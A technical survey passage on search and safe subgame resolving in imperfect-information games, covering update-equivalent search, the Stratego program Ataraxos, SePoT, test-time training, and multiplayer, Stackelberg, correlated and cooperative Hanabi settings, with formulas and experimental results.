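Self-play training changes a policy through many small updates, each of which makes the more successful actions more likely. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, treat search as one more of these updates. A search method is update-equivalent to a learning algorithm if, at every information set, it plays with the probabilities that the algorithm would have after its next update. The program needs to calculate the update only for the decision it faces:

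1. It samples histories from its current information set, assuming that everyone has followed the policy so far.
2. It tries each legal action in these histories and lets the policy play both sides from there.
3. It averages the results for each action.
4. It shifts the policy's probabilities toward the better actions and picks a move from the new probabilities.

For two-player zero-sum games, the update comes from an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent:

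$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\Bigl[\pi(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\Bigr]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}.$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability for action $a$, $q(a)$ is the average result from step 3 and $\eta$ is the step size. The magnet $\rho$ is a reference policy, such as choosing every action equally often, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the update pulls the policy toward it. Without a magnet, the rule multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta q(a)}$ and rescales. Repeating that update in zero-sum games tends to make the policy cycle, and the magnet dampens the cycling.

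The search skips states that the player can rule out. It still avoids strategy fusion, because the policy chooses each side's moves using only what that side knows. If the player bluffs in a simulated game, the opponent responds without seeing the player's cards. But the opponent's policy is fixed, so the search cannot show how the opponent would adapt if the player bluffed more often.

### Why the size of the step matters

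KLSS failed in the 100-number guessing game because it corrected the whole error separately for every number. Update-equivalent search also calculates each correction as if the rest of the policy stays fixed, but the step size limits the combined size of the corrections.

Suppose the program's policy again chooses heads 52% of the time with every number, and the learned policy for the opponent chooses heads 60% of the time. The opponent wins when the choices match, so heads is worth −0.2 to the program and tails 0.2. The table shows the result of the update without a magnet. This result is the same for every number, so it also describes the program's overall strategy.

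| Step size | Frequency of heads | Program's average loss against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.96 |
| unlimited | 0% | 1 |

A small step removes the error here, while a large one does almost as much damage as KLSS did.

Sokota and colleagues prove that in games where all players receive the same payoff, a small enough step at every information set never lowers the average result, provided the policy gives every action some probability. They tested this on a version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Search raised the average score from 23.66 to 24.28 out of 25, taking about two seconds per move. As the step size increased, the benefit grew and then shrank, and very large steps made play worse than no search.

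They have no such proof for zero-sum games. In small games, repeated updates approached equilibrium when the researchers gradually weakened the regularization, but this doesn't guarantee that any single update helps. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that if the magnet stays fixed and keeps pulling, the updates lead to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favor better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, so some exploitability remains.

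The zero-sum tests used phantom tic-tac-toe and a small version of Dark Hex, which both have almost no public information. Starting from a policy that moved at random, search reduced estimated exploitability from 78 to 50 in the first game and from 74 to 50 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. These estimates come from training an opponent to exploit the program, so the true figures could be higher. Ten million steps of training with the same kind of update lowered the estimates to 15 and 20 without search, so the one extra update made by search cannot replace a good policy.

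### Ataraxos

The Stratego program Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this kind of search. A move network supplies the policy and estimates who will win. A belief network, trained on self-play games, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.

On each turn, Ataraxos plays out 1,000 simulated continuations, each 40 moves long, and divides them among its legal moves. With 20 legal moves, it would sample about 50 arrangements and try every move against each. It averages the network's evaluations of the final positions and updates its probabilities by

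$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\propto\Bigl[e^{q(a)}\rho(a)^{0.002}\pi(a)^{0.02}\Bigr]^{\frac{1}{0.022}}.$$

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Suppose the network and the magnet both give two moves equal probability. If search finds one move better by 0.01, Ataraxos chooses it about 61% of the time. If the difference is 0.1, it chooses the better move about 99% of the time. This update is a much larger step than those used in training. Sokota and colleagues argue that the larger step is acceptable because it affects only the current decision and uses more accurate values.

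They measured how much each part of the search contributed, using Elo, a rating system based on game results.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2148 |
| No pull toward the magnet | 1.26 | 2174 |
| No pull toward the network's policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

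The full search gained 123 Elo points, which would normally mean scoring about 67% against the network alone. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego because strong players randomize so much. Removing the pull toward the network's policy made the program 362 points worse than it was without search. The researchers explain that, without this pull, the search exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

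Using search, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind that did not play as well as top humans.

In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, Niemeijer played the program with and without search. The network alone beat him 26 to 21 with 3 draws. The version with search then beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already learned something about the program's style.

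Search improved both programs, but their networks were already strong without it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a policy trained by plain self-play was enough to beat the two strongest human players of the strategy game Generals.io, 189–67 and 32–18.

Nobody has measured how exploitable Ataraxos is, and its search has no safety guarantee. The belief network models the opponent as playing like Ataraxos, so the search works from fixed beliefs, as unsafe solving does. Extra computing time also has limited benefit, because it improves the estimates but the search still makes only a single update. Sokota and colleagues suggest that ideas from knowledge-limited solving might remove this limit.

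### Full search where the public state is small

SePoT, an algorithm by Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, plays directly from the policy network while the public state is large and switches to safe resolving once the public state is small enough to list.

Their Battleships example shows why the list must include states the player knows to be false. Each side has one ship left to find, and each of these ships has two possible positions, so the public state contains four combinations. The player knows where their own ship is and considers only two of them possible. If a solver starts from those two alone, it effectively assumes the opponent knows where the player's ship is. Such an opponent wins within two turns, while the player needs at least three, so every shot seems certain to lose. Ataraxos avoids this problem by taking the opponent's moves from a fixed policy, but SePoT solves for both sides,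 so it needs all four combinations.

SePoT gets its values at the edge of the search from a second network, called a critic, which learns from the same self-play games as the policy. For each history, the critic estimates what the player would earn if the opponent followed the learned policy or one of several altered versions of it. Modicum's biased blueprints work in much the same way, but SePoT learns its alterations from the directions in which training has been moving the policy. The value of an information set $s$ at the edge is

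$$v(s)=\min_f\frac{\sum_{h\in s}\pi_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,f)}{\sum_{h\in s}\pi_{-i}(h)},$$

where $f$ runs over the opponent's versions, $u_i(h,f)$ is the critic's estimate and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching $h$. For example, suppose $s$ contains two histories with weights 3/4 and 1/4. If one version gives the player 0.4 and −0.8 in these histories, the average is 0.1. If another gives 0 and 0.6, the average is 0.15. The opponent prefers the first version, so the value is 0.1.

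The critic also supplies the opponent's payoffs for leaving the resolving gadget, and the policy network supplies the player's own range. SePoT can therefore start a search at any point, even if it has not searched earlier in the game.

Resolving would be safe if the values were perfect and the solution exact. In practice, the learned policy is only close to equilibrium, the opponent's list may lack the best replies, and the critic makes errors. In Leduc hold'em and five-card Goofspiel, SePoT was no more exploitable than the network alone and was often less exploitable.

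In larger games, SePoT searched a subgame only if it had fewer histories than a set limit, either 25,000 or 100,000. With the larger limit, its average reward against the network was 0.835 in 5 × 5 Battleships and 0.421 in the 7 × 7 game, but at most 0.035 in Goofspiel. Public states in Goofspiel usually stay large, so SePoT could seldom search.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) is a system for competitive Pokémon battles, where each side has around 100 combinations of actions per turn. It keeps the combinations to which its policy gives high probability and solves the smaller game with CFR.

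### Training during the game

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* goes beyond a single update. Kubicek and colleagues copy the network's weights and continue training the copy from the current situation until time runs out. The next decision starts from the updated weights.

A belief model generates a sequence of moves leading to one possible state, the network plays both sides from there to the end of the game, and the program uses the result to update the network's weights. It never lists the subgame. The belief model can generate states from the whole public state or, in the knowledge-limited version, only from the player's own information set.

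For safe resolving, a small temporary network determines whether the opponent enters the subgame or leaves. It compares the results of the simulated games with the opponent's expected value under the blueprint. The resolving gadget suits this method because it adds only a choice between two actions. In the Maxmargin gadget, the opponent would have to choose among all their starting information sets, whose number is unknown to the program in a large game.

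When the program trains on fixed beliefs instead, its only protection is a magnet fixed at the blueprint. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the whole game is solved in this way, exploitability is at most

$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\lambda}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the blueprint's exploitability (added over both players), $M$ is the largest payoff and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. The bound is loose. With $M=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, it is about 0.46 for a blueprint with exploitability 0.01, and 0.045 for one with exploitability 0.0001. It also doesn't cover the use of fixed beliefs in just one subgame, which can do more harm to the full strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a fixed magnet kept the strategy near equilibrium, while a magnet that moved with the policy let it drift toward an exploitable best response.

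In small games, the program had up to ten seconds of training per decision. Resolving improved highly exploitable blueprints the most, but it slightly increased exploitability when it started from the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel. The guarantee for resolving requires an exact solution, and Kubicek and colleagues suspect that short training times and noisy estimates caused the increase.

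The larger tests used ten-card Goofspiel and Battleship on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 boards, with 10 or 30 seconds per decision. The opponents were blueprints from separate training runs, and these blueprints received the same amount of extra training from the start of the game. Training from the current situation won over 80% of Battleship games. Every version also did better than update-equivalent search, which gained very little in Battleship. The comparison did not include Stratego, so it doesn't show that the method would improve Ataraxos.

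Fixed beliefs often beat resolving in these matches. The knowledge-limited version seemed to do worse with more time, and the Battleships example suggests a possible reason. If every simulated game has the player's ships in their true positions, longer training gives the simulated opponent more chance to learn where they are.

The program discards its new weights after each game. In early experiments without this reset, training for one situation damaged play in others, because the same network handles them all.

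## Teams, many players and mixed interests

Safe resolving limits what the opponent can earn. In a two-player zero-sum game, this also protects the resolving player, who keeps every chip the opponent fails to win. This last step of the safety argument requires exactly two sides with opposed interests. In other games, a program can limit an opponent to a stated value and still end up worse off.

### Why an equilibrium strategy no longer protects

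Li and Huang (2026) give a three-player example in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*. Players 1 and 2 move at the same time, and player 3 has no decision to make.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Payoff to player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | Leave | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A and Stay form an exact equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. If player 2 stays, player 1 earns 0 whichever move they make. Player 1 can therefore switch to B without losing anything, but player 2 then loses 1 to player 3. This could not happen with only two players, because player 2 would have to earn 0 whenever player 1 did. Leaving would have kept player 2 safe, but staying and leaving each belong to an equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium doesn't tell player 2 which move is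 safe.

Li and Huang therefore judge all the players' strategies together. Their best-response gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. Player 1's switch raises it from 0 to 1, because player 2 would now gain 1 by leaving. They prove that when one player resolves a subgame, the gap rises by at most

$$A+\epsilon+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

- $A$ is the most the resolving player could gain in the subgame if the others kept to the blueprint.
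- $\epsilon$ is how far the new solution falls short of that gain.
- $M_q$ is how much opponent $q$ could gain over their blueprint values by playing a best response inside the subgame.
- $\Theta$ limits how much the players' total payoff can change. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.

In the example, player 3's $M$ is 1 and the other terms are 0, so the bound detects the harm to player 2 through player 3's gain.

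This checks a finished solution and doesn't guarantee that resolving will be safe. If the bound is too high, the program keeps the blueprint. The resolving gadget can't guarantee safety either, because its starting probabilities should include every player's contribution except that of the opponent deciding whether to enter. Two opponents would need two different sets, but the gadget has only one.

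Li and Huang tested the check on three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. They counted a new solution as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. The standard gadget produced harmful solutions in 29% of cases in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc. The check rejected all of these and accepted 41% of all solutions in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, resolving typically took 170 minutes and the check took 27 seconds.

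A larger gap doesn't always leave the resolving player worse off. In another of Li and Huang's examples, a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent can either take 1 from the resolver at once or enter a subgame. In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the resolver then plays a move that yields 0. Resolving finds a move that wins 1 instead. This doubles the gap, because the opponent would now gain 2 instead of 1 by not entering, but the resolver's worst result is still −1. Some of the "harmful" solutions may likewise leave the resolver no worse off.

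The theorem also covers only subgames that the program solves to the end. Pluribus, which has no safety guarantee, usually stops its search earlier.

### When one side commits first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower who knows that strategy plays a best response. If there are several best responses, the theory usually assumes the follower picks the one the leader prefers. Researchers have used these games to plan airport patrols and protect wildlife from poachers. The payoffs need not add up to zero, so lowering the follower's expected payoff can also lower the leader's.

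Ling and Brown (2021) illustrate this in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* with a game in which chance picks the left or right branch with equal probability, and the follower then either exits or enters a subgame. The table lists the leader's payoff first in each pair.

| Branch | Follower exits | Subgame under the blueprint | Subgame after unsafe search | Safe limit on the follower's value |
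|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | at least 0 |
| Right | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | at most 2 |

Under the blueprint, the follower enters on the left and exits on the right, and the leader averages 1.5. Unsafe search raises the leader's payoff by 1 in both subgames. But the follower, knowing that the leader will search, now exits on the left and enters on the right, and the leader's average falls to 0.5.

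Ling and Brown prevent this by keeping the follower's best response unchanged. They set a minimum on the follower's value in subgames the follower is meant to enter, and a maximum in subgames the follower is meant to avoid. Within these limits, the leader can correctly treat the follower's route into the subgame as fixed. The same assumption makes unsafe solving fail in poker.

To set the limits on the follower's values, the program compares the follower's best and second-best actions under the blueprint. If they are worth 3 and 2, for example, it requires the first to be worth at least 2.5 and the second at most 2.5. When an action can lead to several subgames, it divides the slack among them, much as Reach solving divides a gift among subgames. The program can then solve the subgame by mixed-integer programming, or use a gadget that gives the leader a payoff of minus infinity if the follower's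 value violates a limit.

Finding an exact Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in games with chance or hidden information, so search can save a lot of time. In five-card Goofspiel where tied prizes are discarded, the leader's blueprint earned 5.03. Search raised this to 5.29 with at most 100 seconds per subgame. A whole-game solver had found no improvement after 10,000 seconds but reached 5.65 after 18,000.

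Gains were smaller in Leduc hold'em with a 10% house fee. In the smallest version, search improved the leader's result from −0.174 to −0.169, while solving the whole game gave −0.134. One likely reason is that the method keeps the follower's original plan even when another plan would suit the leader better. In a slightly larger version, Ling and Brown loosened the limits by multiplying the slack. A factor of 4 improved the result from −0.186 to −0.178, but a factor of 8 gave −0.212, worse than the blueprint's −0.191.

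### When a mediator recommends moves

Players with partly shared interests can sometimes do better with a mediator who gives each of them private recommendations. Each driver at a traffic light, for example, does best to obey their own signal if the others obey theirs. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator recommends one action at each decision and stops advising any player who disobeys, and no player can gain by disobeying.

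The mediator's correlation plan gives joint probabilities for the two players' sequences of actions. The plan can grow with the square of the game's size, and a version of Battleship on a 3 × 2 grid needs over 100 million entries. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) therefore has the mediator start from a blueprint and work out the rest during play. The method applies to two-player games without chance moves.

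They define subgames in the usual way, so that none splits an information set. Once play enters one subgame, it can't reach a separate one, so no entry in the plan combines actions from both. The mediator can therefore recalculate the entries for one subgame without changing the others.

The players' incentives are harder to separate. A player who receives an early recommendation doesn't know which subgame will follow, but does know that the mediator will recalculate whichever one it is. Ling and Fang call the new plan safe if, for every recommendation, the gain from disobeying is either zero or no greater than under the blueprint. The mediator carries three sets of constraints into the subgame:

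- **Later recommendations:** disobeying a recommendation inside the subgame must not become more tempting than the blueprint made it.
- **Obedient players:** each player's value on entering must stay high enough to justify having obeyed earlier.
- **Disobedient players:** the value for someone who has already disobeyed must stay low enough that they gain nothing by it.

Suppose obeying an early recommendation is worth 10 to a player and disobeying is worth 6. The mediator can let the value of obeying fall to 8 and the value of disobeying rise to 8, dividing each change among the subgames that might follow. Within these limits, it looks for the plan with the highest social welfare, which is the sum of both players' payoffs. The blueprint meets the same limits, so an exact solution can't have lower social welfare than the blueprint.

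Ling and Fang tested this on Battleship games in which sinking a ship earns 1 point and losing one costs 2. Each sinking therefore lowers the total payoff by 1, so the players jointly do better if they miss. In the largest test, each player hid a one-square ship among six squares and had three shots. The blueprint chose every action at random, which was already an equilibrium. Recalculating after the first shots raised the total payoff from about −0.44 to −0.28 and took at most ten seconds per subgame. Recalculating brought no improvement in the smallest game, which had three squares and two shots.

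They also used regret minimization on games whose full correlation plan would be too large to store. The solver used less than 2 GB of memory and took under half a second per iteration. The test measured how quickly the solver satisfied the safety constraints, not whether it improved social welfare.

### When partners search separately

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff, so nobody wants to exploit anyone. The danger is that partners misunderstand each other. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and can give each other only a limited number of hints, so good players rely on conventions that give extra meaning to each hint, play or discard.

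Suppose that under the blueprint, a player hints "red" only when the partner's newest card is safe to play. A player who searches may find another reason to give that hint. This does no harm if the partner follows the blueprint, because the searching player has accounted for that response. But a partner who also searches will falsely believe that the newest card is safe and may choose a new plan based on that belief.

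*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents two ways to avoid this, together called SPARTA. In single-agent search, the players agree that only one of them will search. That player tracks the probability of each hand they might hold, simulates each legal action with everyone following the blueprint afterwards, and picks the action with the highest average score.

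In joint search, the players agree in advance on the blueprint and the search procedure, including the random numbers it uses. When one player searches, the others repeat the calculation. They can't see that player's information, so they run the search for every hand the player could be looking at, given what is common knowledge. They can then tell which of those hands are consistent with the player's action. The searching player has to run the same searches, even for hands they know to be impossible, so that everyone keeps the same public beliefs.

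With two players, there can be almost 10 million such hands, so the players agree on a limit, such as 10,000, and may postpone the calculation until later hints and plays have brought the number within it. A player follows the blueprint until they have caught up on their partner's earlier searches. Everyone can tell when this happens, because the number of possible hands depends only on common knowledge. With a limit of 10,000, the players could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%, but they needed about 1,000 times as many simulated games.

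The table shows two-player results published in 2020. The maximum score is 25.

| Blueprint | No search | Single-agent search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD (learned) | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

The previous record was 24.08. With SAD, joint search raised the share of perfect games from 56.1% to 75.5%. Experienced players estimated that top humans might play 60% to 70% of games perfectly, though no reliable statistics exist.

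Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't lower the expected score below the blueprint's, apart from an error of at most

$$\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt N},$$

where $T$ is the maximum length of the game, $\Delta$ the range of rewards, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulated games per decision. No gadget is needed, because an improvement for one player is an improvement for all. The bound itself is very loose. With 60 turns, a range of 25 and 20 actions, 10,000 simulations would give a possible loss of 600 points in a game with a maximum of 25. The measured scores are much better evidence that the method works in Hanabi.

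Later gains in the two-player game were tiny. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a score of 24.62 for a method that retrains the policy during play, compared with 24.61 for joint SPARTA, which is well within the margin of error. For games with more players, *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists record scores between 24.83 and 24.96, all from adding SPARTA to a hand-written program.

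SPARTA assumes that every player knows the others' policies exactly, which is rarely true when a partner is human. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) starts from a policy trained to imitate people and penalizes search for moving away from it. The resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as the original and scored much higher when playing with copies of itself.

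### Teams with a common opponent

Bridge partners and colluding poker players have to coordinate while competing against someone else. If the two sides' payoffs add up to zero, the last step of the safety argument holds again, with a team in place of a player. But teammates don't all know the same things. Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* that this prevents ordinary subgame solving, because the game tree can't directly represent the team's strategies.

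In a small guessing game, two partners secretly choose heads or tails, and they win if their choices match and the opponent fails to guess them. If each partner flips their own coin, they win a quarter of the time. If both follow a single secret coin flip made beforehand, they always match and win half the time. Each partner chooses heads half the time in both cases, so a program can't distinguish the two strategies using a separate range for each partner and has to track their joint plan.

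One solution is to imagine a coordinator who knows only what all the team's members know in common and tells each member what to do with every possible private holding. This resembles the thought experiment behind ReBeL, in which players announce their probabilities to a referee. The number of possible instructions grows exponentially with the number of holdings. A member with ten possible cards and two actions could receive any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 instructions. With hold'em's 1,326 starting hands, the number would be 2¹³²⁶.

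In *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games*, Zhang, Carminati and colleagues (2022) avoid listing every belief the team's coordinator could hold by starting from a blueprint that mixes only a few complete plans. A belief is the set of histories that fit the plan and the team's common knowledge. Each plan without randomness leads to at most one belief in a given situation, so a blueprint that mixes 100 plans produces at most 100 beliefs there. The program improves the team's strategy by repeatedly finding the best mixture of the plans it has and adding new plans that do best against the opponent's reply to that mixture.

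Their method, team-maxmargin, applies Maxmargin to these beliefs. Zhang and colleagues prove that using it throughout the game never makes the team more exploitable.

They tested it on 16 small games, including versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and a simplified bridge ending, each with a team playing against one opponent. They deliberately stopped the blueprint calculations early, which left plenty of room for improvement. When search had about as much time per move as the whole-game solver needs for one step, it closed an average of 39% of the gap between the blueprint's value and the equilibrium value. With five times as long, it closed about 65%, though results for individual games ranged from 8.5% to 95%. In the largest Leduc game, the team's result against a best response improved from −6.67 to −1.15, compared with an equilibrium value of 0.95.

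Finding the best new plan is still NP-hard, although integer-programming software often solves this problem in practice. A short list of plans also doesn't reduce the number of histories in the public state. The program must still process all of them and everything that can follow, so a game with a very large closure remains impractical to solve even if the team uses only a few plans.
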